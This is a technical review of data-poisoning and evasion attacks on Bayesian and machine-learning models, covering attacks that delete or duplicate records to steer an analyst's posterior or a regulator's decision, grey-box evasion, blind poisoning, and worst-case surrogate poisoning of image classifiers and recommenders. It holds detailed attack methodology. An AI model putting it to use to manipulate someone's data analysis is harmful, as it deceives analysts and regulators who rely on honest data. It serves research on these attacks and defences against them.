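The attacks on hidden Markov and Gaussian models corrupt the inputs to a trained model. Carreau and colleagues instead study a white-box attacker who poisons the training data, but only by deleting or duplicating genuine records. The victim is a Bayesian analyst, who works with a probability distribution over the model's parameters rather than a single best estimate. Every step of the attack therefore involves averages over unknown parameters, but these describe the victim's uncertainty rather than the attacker's.

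### How a record's weight changes the posterior

A Bayesian victim has a prior of their own, $\pi(\theta)$, which expresses their beliefs about the parameters $\theta$ before they see any data. Each record $X_i$ then multiplies the probability of every $\theta$ by the likelihood $\pi(X_i \mid \theta)$, which is how probable the record would be if $\theta$ were the truth. Rescaling the product so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, the victim's beliefs after seeing the data. Deleting a record removes its factor from the product, and entering it twice squares the factor. If $w_i$ is the number of copies of record $i$ and $f_i(\theta) = \log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)$, the victim ends up with

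$$\pi_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\, \pi(\theta) \exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)\Bigr),$$

where $Z(w)$ does the rescaling. In an honest dataset every $w_i$ is 1.

Suppose a hospital tries a treatment on 12 patients and 7 recover. If the victim starts by treating every recovery rate as equally likely, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 6 (one more than the numbers of recoveries and failures), and its mean is $8/14$, or 0.57. An attacker who deletes two recoveries and duplicates two failures changes the parameters to 6 and 8, which lowers the mean to 0.43. The treatment now seems to fail more often than it works, although every record in the dataset is genuine.

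### The gradient as a difference of two averages

The attacker starts from a target posterior $\pi_A$, the beliefs they want the victim to hold, and looks for the weights that bring the victim closest to it:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |w_i - 1| \le B, \quad w_i \in \{0, 1, \ldots, L\}.$$

The budget $B$ limits the number of deletions and extra copies, and $L$ limits the copies of any one record. Both limits represent the risk of discovery.

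Trying every combination of records is infeasible. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) ask how few deletions would overturn an honest analyst's conclusion. They estimate that checking every way to drop 0.1 percent of 16,560 records would take about $10^{48}$ years.

Carreau and colleagues use the gradient instead. Inserting the formula for $\pi_w$ into the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives

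$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w\bigr) = C - \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[f_i(\theta)] + \log Z(w),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the weights. $Z(w)$ is the integral of $\pi(\theta)\exp(\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta))$, so differentiating it with respect to $w_i$ brings down a factor of $f_i(\theta)$. Dividing by $Z(w)$ then turns the integral into the average of $f_i$ under the poisoned posterior. Hence

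$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[f_i(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[f_i(\theta)].$$

A record with a positive gradient fits the victim's current beliefs better than the target beliefs, so the attacker wants to give it less weight. In the hospital example, the gradient is 0.31 for each recovery and −0.31 for each failure. The attacker can estimate both averages by sampling parameters from the two distributions, without computing $Z(w)$, which is usually intractable. For most models, the attacker draws these samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which the victim also uses to compute the posterior.

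Differentiating again gives the covariance of $f_i$ and $f_j$ under $\pi_w$. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so the objective is convex in $w$. If the attacker could use fractional weights, every local minimum would also be a global one.

Carreau and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance from the best fractional weights shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the proof requires strictly positive curvature in every direction. That condition fails in the hospital example, where it makes no difference which recovery the attacker deletes. It also fails in their simulated regression with 100 records, because each $f_i$ is a combination of the same six functions of the parameters, so the matrix has at most six directions with curvature. The problem is still convex, and other step-size schedules have weaker guarantees.

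### From fractional weights to whole records

The main method, rounded relaxation, ignores the whole-number requirement until the end:

1. Start with every weight at 1.
2. Sample parameters from the posterior under the current weights and from the target, and estimate the gradient.
3. Take a step downhill, then move to the nearest weights that respect the budget and the limit on copies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated improvement is negligible.
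5. Round to the nearest whole-number weights within the budget.

One variant replaces the plain step with Adam. Another uses the estimated covariance matrix to account for curvature. In the rounding step, a weight moves to the next whole number away from 1 if it is more than halfway there. If the budget can't cover all such weights, those closest to the next number take priority.

Rounding can undo the attack. In the hospital example, identical records have identical gradients, so with a budget of 4 the method lowers the weights of all seven recoveries to 0.71 and raises those of all five failures to 1.4. These weights produce the target posterior exactly, but they all round back to 1. Real records are rarely identical, yet Carreau and colleagues see a milder form of the same problem. As the budget grows, fewer of the relaxed weights are whole numbers before rounding, and the rounded attack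 can become less effective.

Coordinate descent avoids this by changing one whole record at a time. At each step, the attacker re-estimates the gradient and makes the single deletion or duplication with the largest predicted improvement. The attacker stops when no change looks worthwhile or after a set number of iterations. On the hospital data, the version that uses only the gradient ends after three deletions and one duplication, with a posterior mean of 0.42 against a target of 0.43.

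A baseline attack adapted from the fast gradient sign method estimates the gradient once and changes the $B$ records where the gradient is largest.

### Regression slopes, house prices and spam

In the simulated regression, the attacker wants the victim to believe that a slope of about 0.3 is zero, with everything else in the posterior unchanged. Changing 20 of the 100 records makes the poisoned posterior overlap substantially with the target posterior, and changing 30 makes their means almost identical. The one-shot baseline leaves a much larger divergence between the two posteriors, and with more than 30 changes it pushes the slope past zero.

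The attack depends on records that lie far from the regression line. In tests with different levels of noise in the data, ten changes had almost no effect at the lowest levels but brought the slope down to about 0.05 at the highest. However, the attacker's gradient estimates are noisiest for these same outlying records. Nguyen and colleagues show that in a simple normal model, a record's influence on the estimated mean grows in proportion to its distance from the average, while the sampling noise in the estimated influence eventually grows with the square of that distance.

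The attacker can also target the victim's confidence. Changing 25 of the 100 records doubles the posterior standard deviation of the slope, mostly by deleting points at the extremes of the predictor, which constrain the slope.

In a test on 404 records of Boston house prices, the attacker targets the coefficient for the number of rooms. Thirty changes (about 7 percent of the data) reduce its posterior mean from 3.2 to 0.8 and leave the coefficient for house age largely unchanged. The attack mostly deletes expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. Computing the attack took 82 seconds with coordinate descent and 18 seconds with the curvature-based version of rounded relaxation.

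An experiment with a spam filter showed a weakness in the objective. The attacker wanted the victim to conclude that the word "your" indicates a legitimate message. The crude baseline needed 25 changes to make the victim at least 90 percent sure of this, and neither of the more careful methods reached that level at any budget tested. The careful methods achieved a lower divergence, but only because they protected the coefficients of the other 47 words, which this attacker may not care about.

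### Steering a few quantities

In 2026, Naveiro and colleagues removed the need to specify a whole posterior. They keep the deletions and duplications but replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a chosen class of functions. With a rich class, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are equal. With a class built from a few functions $h_1, \ldots, h_m$, the attacker only has to give a target average $m_j$ for each, and the squared discrepancy and its gradient become

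$$F(w) = \sum_j \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h_j] - m_j\bigr)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = 2 \sum_j \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h_j] - m_j\bigr)\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(h_j, f_i).$$

If the victim's average for $h_j$ is too high, the attacker reduces the weight of records whose log-likelihood rises with $h_j$. The gradient is a product of two unknown averages, the errors and the covariances. Estimating both from the same posterior samples would bias the product, so the algorithm estimates the errors from one half of the samples and the covariances from the other. The rest of the method is the rounded relaxation or coordinate descent described above.

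This flexibility makes the attacker's optimization problem nonconvex. The theory guarantees only that the search finds weights from which no small step helps much. With a fixed number of samples per step, the bound on how much a small step could help doesn't shrink to zero, however long the search runs. The theory also assumes independent samples, which MCMC doesn't provide.

In a simulated regression with 200 records and two correlated predictors, the attacker wants to move the first coefficient from 2 to 0. With 100 changes, targeting that coefficient alone succeeds but also shifts the second coefficient from −0.8 to 0.7. Targeting the full posterior keeps the second near −0.6 but only lowers the first to 0.5.

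A second experiment uses 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The victim, a regulator, estimates how much more zinc there is at frequently flooded sites. With the clean data, the estimated effect is 0.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (a range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability) from 0.18 to 0.66. An optimised attack that deletes 20 sites reduces the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. A simpler attack, which scores each site by how strongly it supports a flooding effect and deletes the top 20, leaves an estimate of 0.27 and an interval that still excludes zero. The two attacks have only 8 deleted sites in common because the optimised one also exploits the other covariates and the correlation between neighbouring sites.

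### Reversing a decision

Often the attacker cares about what the victim does, not what they believe. A Bayesian victim chooses the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. If the attacker wants action $d_A$, they consider each rival action $d_k$ and its utility gap

$$g_k(\theta) = u(d_k, \theta) - u(d_A, \theta),$$

where $u$ is now the victim's utility. The victim chooses $d_A$ for certain if every gap has a negative average under $\pi_w$. These averages are posterior quantities like any others, so Naveiro and colleagues give each of them a target of $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a safety margin. If the total (Euclidean) distance from the targets falls below $\gamma$, every average gap must be negative and the attack succeeds, even if it misses the targets themselves. For continuous decisions, such as a price, the attacker makes the expected slope of the utility zero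 at the desired value.

With more than two actions, this objective can work against the attacker. Suppose $\gamma$ is 50, and the average gaps are −500 for one rival action and +20 for another. Only the second rival needs to become less attractive, but the first contributes $450^2$ to the objective and the second $70^2$, so the attacker would put most of the effort into making the first more attractive. Penalising only the gaps above $-\gamma$ would avoid this.

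The paper's experiment has two actions, so the problem doesn't arise there. A regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce radon. The work costs 2,000, and without it the expected health cost is about 2,188, so the regulator orders the work. The attacker, perhaps a developer, wants to avoid the work and may delete only the records of homes in other counties. Deleting seven records lowers the regulator's estimate of the expected health cost to 1,976, which is less than the cost of the work, so the regulator no longer orders it.

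Changing records from other counties can affect the prediction for Lake County because the victim's model is hierarchical. The model estimates each county's radon level partly from that county's homes and partly from a pattern shared by all counties. Most of the change comes from the deletions lowering the predicted level for Lake County. They also shrink the estimated variation between homes, so the model predicts fewer of the very high readings that contribute heavily to the expected cost. The average gap goes from 188 to −24. This misses the target of −50 by less than the margin of 50, so the decision still changes.

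### A margin smaller than the sampling error

The attacker estimates the gaps from samples, so Naveiro and colleagues describe success as certified "up to Monte Carlo precision". This qualification matters more when the margin is small.

Suppose an attack gives a rival action a true average gap of −3, and the gap has a standard deviation of 200 across the victim's posterior. With 2,500 independent samples, the Monte Carlo error is typically $200/\sqrt{2500} = 4$, which is larger than the size of the gap. The estimated gap is therefore positive in about 23 percent of attempts, and the attacker wrongly discards a successful attack. A failed attack with a true gap of +3 looks successful equally often. With 40,000 samples, the typical error falls to 1, and each mistake occurs in about 1 in 700 attempts.

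Drawing more samples doesn't help the attacker if the victim's own calculation is noisy. A victim who also uses 2,500 samples will keep the original action 23 percent of the time, even if the attacker has computed the gap perfectly. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, the attacker needs a true margin of about 9.

In the radon experiment, the average gap with six deletions is 0.0, with a Monte Carlo error of about 2. The samples therefore can't determine the gap's sign, although Naveiro and colleagues conclude that six deletions don't reverse the decision and that seven is the smallest budget that works. The search is also heuristic, so there may be a better set of six. With seven deletions, the gap is −24, about 12 times the Monte Carlo error, so sampling error doesn't put that result in doubt.

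For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues sensibly suggest computing a confidence interval for the result after the most damaging deletions. If the whole interval lies beyond the point where the conclusion changes, they call the analysis fragile. If the interval includes that point, they give no verdict and recommend more samples.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the rule to a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,560 records. With 4,000 samples, they couldn't tell whether deleting up to 1 percent of the records could change the estimated effect on profits from slightly negative and uncertain to significantly positive. Carreau and colleagues attack the same trial and report that 20 deletions and duplications are enough to move the estimate from −4.71 to 6.28, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.02 to 12.43.

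The lower end of that interval is barely above zero. With 4,000 independent samples its Monte Carlo error would be about 0.14, so a victim who repeated the analysis would find zero inside the interval nearly half the time. Nguyen and colleagues instead calculate the interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which puts the lower end at −0.03 given the reported standard deviation of 3.22. The attack certainly changes the sign of the estimate, but it has about an even chance of producing a significant effect.

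### The victim's uncertainty and the attacker's

Both papers describe white-box attacks. In the 2025 study, the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. In the 2026 study, an attacker who targets a decision also knows the victim's utility function. The random $\theta$ in the formulas expresses the victim's uncertainty about the world. An attacker with a perfect copy of the victim's computer would find the same posterior on it, so this uncertainty would remain.

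An attacker who didn't know the victim's prior would need a second average outside the first. Let $\omega$ be a scenario, as before, and $\pi_{w,\omega}$ the posterior that the victim would reach in it. The attacker would solve

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_{w,\omega}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

and, if only the prior is unknown, the gradient would become

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi_{w,\omega}}[f_i(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[f_i(\theta)].$$

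An average of convex functions is convex, so the relaxed problem stays convex. The attacker could draw one prior per step and sample from the resulting posterior. However, they would lose much of the benefit of starting each Markov chain where the last one ended, a shortcut both papers use. If some of the victim's records are unknown, $\omega$ also includes those records, and the attacker can only choose weights for the records they can reach. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* adds an outer average of this kind for attacks on a Bayesian model's inputs.

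To change the victim's decision, the attacker should work out the victim's choice in each scenario and only then average over scenarios, because the victim averages over $\theta$ before choosing an action. Suppose the victim has one of two priors with equal probability. One attack produces a gap of −60 under the first prior and +20 under the second, and another produces −5 under both. An attacker who pools all the sampled parameters gets average gaps of −20 and −5, and so prefers the first attack, which works only half the time, to the second, which always works.

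Neither paper optimises such an outer average, but Carreau and colleagues test attackers who assume the wrong prior. They planned attacks on the house-price model under three priors, then tried each attack on victims using each of those priors. The table gives the divergence from the target posterior after 30 changes, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Prior assumed by the attacker | Victim with horseshoe prior | Victim with vague normal prior | Victim with informative normal prior |
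|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Horseshoe | 22.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Vague normal | 23.3 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Informative normal | 24.0 | 15.6 | 16.2 |

Assuming the wrong prior barely weakens the attack, because with 404 records the data largely determine the posterior. When the victim uses a horseshoe prior, which favours coefficients close to zero but allows a few large ones, the attack still achieves at least 97 percent of the reduction that a fully informed attacker gets. The paper reports that the divergence is lowest when the priors match, but for a victim with the vague prior, a mismatched attack does equally well within the reported error. A strong prior, however, protects the victim whether or not the attacker knows it. Making the informative prior much more confident kept the rooms coefficient between 1.4 and 1.6 after the attack, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 under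 the other two priors.

Naveiro and colleagues don't run a comparable test, and their radon attack looks more fragile. It leaves the expected health cost only 24 below the cost of the work, a gap of about 1 percent. If the regulator's true figure for the work were 1,970 instead of 2,000, the same seven deletions would fail. A slightly different prior for how much counties resemble one another could also make them fail, because the deletions affect the estimate for Lake County only through what the counties share.

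## Planning against several candidate models, or against the worst one

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua propose a grey-box attack on the inputs of a trained Bayesian model. The attacker merges the predictions of several candidate models into one distribution and attacks that distribution. This differs from averaging the attacker's utility over the candidates. An attacker without trustworthy probabilities for the candidates needs a different criterion, which is usually to plan for the worst candidate.

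### Merging the candidates' predictions

A Bayesian model responds to an input $x$ with a predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all plausible parameter values. The attacker replaces $x$ with a nearby input $x'$. To move the mean prediction $\mu(x')$ to a target $G^*$, they minimise $(\mu(x') - G^*)^2$. To change the whole distribution, they choose a target distribution and minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between it and the victim's predictive distribution.

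Arce and colleagues develop both attacks for an attacker who knows the model, then extend them to one who doesn't. The grey-box attacker lists models $1, \ldots, K$, gives model $i$ a prior probability $\pi_i$, and computes

$$\bar p(y \mid x') = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p_i(y \mid x'),$$

where $p_i$ is the predictive distribution of model $i$. The white-box algorithm then runs on $\bar p$ as if it were the victim's prediction. The only additional work is to pick a model at random, according to its probability, before sampling that model's parameters. An attacker who sees some of the victim's outputs can also update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

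### Experiments with a single stand-in

The paper's grey-box experiments don't test this proposal, because each uses a single stand-in model rather than a mixture. They do show which gaps in the attacker's knowledge make the attack less effective.

In the main experiment, a winery reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency, which predicts the wine's quality with a small Bayesian neural network. The true measurements imply a market value of about 1.4, and the winery wants the agency to arrive at 3. The winery designs its false report using a model that differs from the agency's in one respect. The table gives the typical distance from the target over four runs, at the largest change tested.

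| What the attacker lacks | Remaining distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | About 0 |
| The network's architecture | About 0 |
| The 4 least predictive measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most predictive measurements | 1.36 |

Not knowing the architecture made almost no difference. The authors call even the last attack reasonably effective, but it reduced the distance by only about 15 percent from its starting value of about 1.6.

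When the attacks targeted the whole predictive distribution, only the attacker without the most predictive measurements did much worse than the white-box attacker. With small changes, the attacker who had the seven best measurements did better than the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have submitted the same false report, so that result must be due to an imperfect search or chance.

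Not knowing the victim's model weakened the attack more in the paper's linear regression, where the attacker's data and prior both differed from the victim's. The attack on the mean worked about as well as the white-box version for small changes but clearly worse for large ones. This is probably because small changes only need to go in the right direction, while an attacker who can reach the target also has to know where to stop. Attempts to quadruple the variance of the prediction without moving its mean failed at every size of change.

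### When merged predictions mislead the attacker

Suppose the victim has one of two models with equal probability, and the attacker wants a prediction of 3. One attack produces a prediction of 1 under one model and 5 under the other, and another attack produces 2.5 under both.

| Prediction of Model 1 | Prediction of Model 2 | Squared error of the merged prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
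| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The merged prediction of the first attack is exactly 3, so an attacker who merges will choose it. But no victim will ever predict 3. Whichever model the victim has, the first attack misses by 2 and the second by only 0.5. For this objective, the difference between the two methods has a simple form:

$$\sum_i \pi_i (\mu_i - G^*)^2 = (\bar\mu - G^*)^2 + \sum_i \pi_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2,$$

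where $\bar\mu$ is the merged mean. Merging drops the last term, which measures how much the candidates disagree about the effect of the attack.

The same thing happens with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to give two classes equal probability. If an attack makes Model 1 give the first class a probability of 0.99 and Model 2 a probability of 0.01, the merged prediction is 0.5 and its divergence is zero. But the actual victim gives one class a probability of 0.99, so the divergence is 1.61. An attack that produces a probability of 0.7 under both models has a divergence of only 0.09, but merging ranks it below the first attack. This matters for one of the paper's own applications, in which the attacker tries to make an image classifier's predictions uncertain.

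The two methods agree when the attacker's utility is linear in the predictive distribution. If the winery's profit were proportional to the predicted value, predictions of 1 and 5 would give the same average profit as a single prediction of 3, so merging them first would make no difference. Utilities based on squared distance, divergence or crossing a decision threshold are not linear.

An attacker who faces one unknown victim should average its utility across the candidate models rather than average the models' predictions. Averaging the predictions is correct when the victim runs all the candidate models and combines their predictions with the same weights the attacker uses.

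The correction takes almost no extra computation. For the squared error, the algorithm again estimates the two factors of the gradient, the error and the slope of the prediction, from separate samples. The attacker draws each set of samples from the whole mixture to attack the merged prediction. To average the utility instead, they pick one model at each step and draw both sets from it, so that each model's error multiplies its own slope.

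### Attacking without a prior

Both methods need the probabilities $\pi_i$, and wrong beliefs can remove most of the attack's effect, as the house-price experiments showed. Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016), in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, study poisoning by an attacker who has no such probabilities. They point out that to learn the distribution of the training data, an attacker must either have inside access or solve the same estimation problem as the victim. Their attacker might also be an ordinary user who submits made-up data to stop an online service from working out the user's income or medical history.

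The victim, whom the paper calls the learner, estimates a parameter $\theta$ from $n$ records. Each record is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise comes from a malicious distribution $G$. The attacker knows which family of distributions the genuine data come from, but not $\theta$, the training set or the learner's algorithm. The attacker chooses $G$ once and gets no feedback. An "informed" learner knows $G$ exactly, while a "blind" learner knows only the family the attacker chose it from. Both are assumed to know $\alpha$, which favors the learner.

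Against an informed learner, the attacker would like to solve

$$\max_{G} \; \inf_{\hat\theta} \; \sup_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2.$$

The inner part is the minimax risk, the expected squared error of the best possible estimator $\hat\theta$ at the value of $\theta$ where that error is largest. The attacker therefore knows that every algorithm the learner might use does badly for at least one value of $\theta$, but not necessarily for every value. For example, a learner who always answers 0.6 makes no error when the true value is 0.6.

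The minimax risk is hard to compute, so the attacker maximises a lower bound on it. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of the corrupted data under two possible values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Le Cam's method gives

$$\text{risk} \;\ge\; \lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2 \left[\frac12 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_2)}\right].$$

If the corrupted data look nearly the same under both values, no learner can reliably tell the two values apart. The attacker therefore picks the malicious distribution that brings $P_1$ and $P_2$ closest together.

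### Random noise and imitation

Beatson and colleagues propose injecting uniformly random data against an informed learner. They conclude that this reduces the effective sample size, the number of clean records that would be equally informative, to at most $n\alpha^2 V/(1-\alpha)$, where $n$ is the total number of records, $\alpha$ is the fraction that are clean, and $V$ is the volume of the set of possible records. Removing the fake records would leave $\alpha n$ clean ones, and the bound is lower than this only if $\alpha < 1/(1+V)$. When $V = 1$, this requires more than half the data to be fake.

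A yes/no survey shows how the attack works. Suppose 20 percent of 10,000 answers are coin flips. The learner knows this, so they subtract the expected 10 percentage points of false yeses and divide by 0.8. If opinion is evenly split, the result is as precise as a survey with 6,400 genuine answers, compared with 8,000 if the attacker had merely destroyed the others. The estimate is noisier but not biased, and the learner can make up for the attack by collecting more data. (The paper's bound is too loose to show this. With two possible answers, $V$ is 2 and the bound is 64,000.)

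For continuous data, the bound can't be right as stated, because the volume depends on the unit of measurement but the Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't. Uniform noise can't hide genuine values concentrated in a narrow range. Suppose half the records are uniform noise between 0 and 1, and nearly all the genuine values lie between 0 and 0.001 under one hypothesis and between 0.001 and 0.002 under the other. The sum of the divergences between the corrupted distributions in both directions is about 6.9, but the paper's theorem allows at most 2.

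Against a blind learner, the attacker can imitate genuine data. Suppose half the survey answers are fake. If 60 percent of real respondents say yes and 40 percent of the fake answers are yes, half of all answers are yes. Swapping the two percentages gives the same total, so the learner cannot tell which group is which, however much data it has. The paper proves that learning is impossible in this sense whenever at least half the data are fake. When less than half are fake, it gives the effective sample size as $n(2\alpha-1)^2/(1-\alpha)$, where $n$ is the number of data points and $\alpha$ is the fraction that are genuine. If 60 percent are genuine, the effective sample size is a tenth of the data.

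This formula stops being useful once three quarters of the data are genuine. One reviewer noted in the published NIPS reviews of *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) that with 90 percent genuine data, the formula multiplies the sample size by 6.4, as if the attack had helped the learner. The authors restrict the result to cases where at most 75 percent of the data are genuine, and acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight.

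The attack still does harm in that range. If 10 percent of the answers are fake and half of all answers are yes, the share of yeses among genuine answers could be anything from 44.4 percent (if every fake answer is a yes) to 55.6 percent (if none is). A larger survey doesn't reduce this uncertainty. The attacker can create it without a prior, knowing only that the answers are yes or no.

An attacker who sees the data can do much more with fewer records. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) describes an earlier result about an attacker who sees both the training set and the one case the learner must classify. This attacker can make any deterministic learner almost certain to misclassify that case by changing a share of the $n$ training records on the order of $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 records, that is on the order of 100.

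### Average, tail and worst case

Many attackers are less ignorant than this. They can list the victim's plausible models and compute what each attack would do, but don't trust any probabilities. They can choose the attack whose lowest utility is highest:

$$\max_z \; \min_i \; u(z, \theta_i).$$

In the invented example below, the probabilities of the three models are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05.

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst 10 percent | Worst case |
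|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.815 | 0.40 | 0 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Averaging selects D and worst-case planning selects F. Choosing F gives up more than 60 percent of the average utility to gain 0.3 against a model with a 5 percent probability. If the attacker believes these probabilities, and the utilities already reflect their attitude to risk, D is the better choice.

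An attacker might choose F because the probabilities may be wrong, but here they would have to be very wrong for F to have the highest average. If Models 1 and 2 keep their relative odds, D has the highest average until the probability of Model 3 reaches 44 percent. E is then best up to 80 percent, and F is best only beyond that. An attacker who plans against the worst model therefore makes the same choice as one who is at least 80 percent sure of Model 3.

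Worst-case planning makes more sense when the victim can respond. A defender who expects D can switch to Model 3, so the attacker can no longer rely on the 5 percent figure. Worst-case planning also suits an attacker who needs the same poison to work on every victim that downloads it, although they could put that need in the utility function instead.

An attacker who plans against the worst case must still judge which models are plausible enough to list. If they add a fourth model that ignores all outside data, every attack has a worst case of zero, so the criterion can't be used to rank them. With continuous parameters, the worst case over all possible values is often just as uninformative. For example, there is always some hidden Markov model in which a forged symbol gives the victim no information. Taking the worst case over a random sample doesn't solve the problem, because 25 models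 drawn from the prior in the table would omit Model 3 about 28 percent of the time.

A compromise is to average over only the least favourable scenarios. The column for the worst 10 percent does this, and it favours E. Financial risk managers call this measure conditional value at risk. For the worst share $\beta$ of scenarios, the attacker maximises

$$\max_{a} \left\{ a - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, a - u(z,\theta))\bigr] \right\}.$$

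With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. The attacker still needs a prior, and a small $\beta$ makes the result depend on the prior's tail, which is usually its least reliable part. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random disturbances, describes the corresponding formula for losses as a way to train models to resist them. Recent poisoning attacks seem mostly to optimize for an approximate worst case instead of using this compromise.

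### Poisoning the worst nearby model

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, consider all the models that a victim might end up with after training on the poisoned data, and try to make the poison work on the least affected one. They can't search that whole set, so they look near a single surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate on the current poisoned data.
2. Shift its parameters a short, fixed distance in the direction that weakens the attack fastest.
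3. Adjust the poison to work better on the shifted model, and repeat.

In one test, the attacker slightly altered 1 percent of the training images to make the victim misclassify one chosen image. With the smaller of two sets of image categories and a moderate limit on the alterations, the method raised the success rate from 35 to 48 percent. With a looser limit, it raised the rate from 73 to 80 percent when the victim had the surrogate's architecture, and from 36 to 42 percent when the victim was a vision transformer, a very different kind of network. Changing the architecture lowered the success rate far more than the method raised it, so the victim's model can evidently be harder to attack than any model near the surrogate.

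He and colleagues also compare this approach with averaging over several architectures and random starting points. Their method succeeded more often than averaging over a few models, and about as often as averaging over more models while taking much less time.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* applies the same idea to recommender systems. The attacker creates fake users, equal to 1 percent of the real ones, to promote five items. The table shows the percentage of real users whose top 20 recommendations include at least one of those items. The results are for a dataset of film ratings and an existing attack called RevAdv.

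| Victim's model | No attack | Poison for the surrogate itself | Poison for the worst nearby model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

The average gain over no attack roughly doubles, from 0.64 to 1.35 percentage points, and the smallest gain rises from 0.25 to 0.58. The paper argues that reducing the attacker's loss against the worst model should reduce the average loss, because the first is an upper bound on the second. But reducing an upper bound doesn't necessarily reduce the average. In the earlier table, Attack F has the best worst case and by far the lowest average.

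The results are also better than worst-case planning alone would explain, because guarding against other models should make the attack less effective against the surrogate, but here it becomes more effective. The shift may help the search find better poison, much as a similar technique helps ordinary training find models that generalise better.

The size of the shift serves as a prior on how far the attacker thinks the victim may be from the surrogate. In the paper's tests, a very small shift performed about the same as the original attack, a moderate one worked best, and a large one made the attack worse, probably because the shifted model no longer resembled a trained recommender. The theory assumes that the victim's parameters lie within this distance of the surrogate's, which is doubtful. These models represent each user and item as a vector and compare vectors by their dot product. Rotating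 all the vectors in the same way can change every parameter without changing any recommendation, so two victims can behave identically even if their parameters are far apart.

Attacks on inputs have developed in the same direction. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) describes an attack that adjusts the surrogate while altering the image. It updates the surrogate's weights to resist the alteration, with a penalty for failing to recognise the original image so that the surrogate remains a plausible victim. Liu, Guo and Gao report a 26.2 percent gain in success rate across ten victims, but their method also uses a second network to learn a better starting point for the alteration, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from adjusting the surrogate.

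An attacker can also combine averaging over several models with planning for the worst case. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) finds, for each surrogate, the small disturbance of the altered image that weakens the attack most, then averages the attack's loss over the surrogates with those disturbances applied. This transferred better to other victims than using one disturbance for all the surrogates, because the surrogates have different weak points.

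## Poisoned images designed on many neural networks

Averaging over surrogates also works for poisoning, but the attacker has to plan for a network that the victim hasn't trained yet. Even an attacker who knows the architecture, the settings and almost all the training data can't work out the final weights, because training is partly random.

### Why the same data produce different networks

A neural network starts from random weights. Training then goes through the data in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights after each batch. It usually also crops and mirrors the images at random (data augmentation). Many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and these random choices determine which set the victim ends up with. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same poisoned dataset may therefore work on one training run and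 fail on the next.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, measured how often this happens. In their example, the attacker wants the victim to classify one particular picture of a bird as a dog, and can slightly alter 500 dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. When they trained 300 victims on the same poisoned data, about half classified the bird as a dog. They designed the poison six times with different random seeds, and each version had almost the same distribution of effects over 300 victims, so it made little difference which one the attacker used.

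For a poisoner, this uncertainty from random training is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the architecture and settings is still epistemic.

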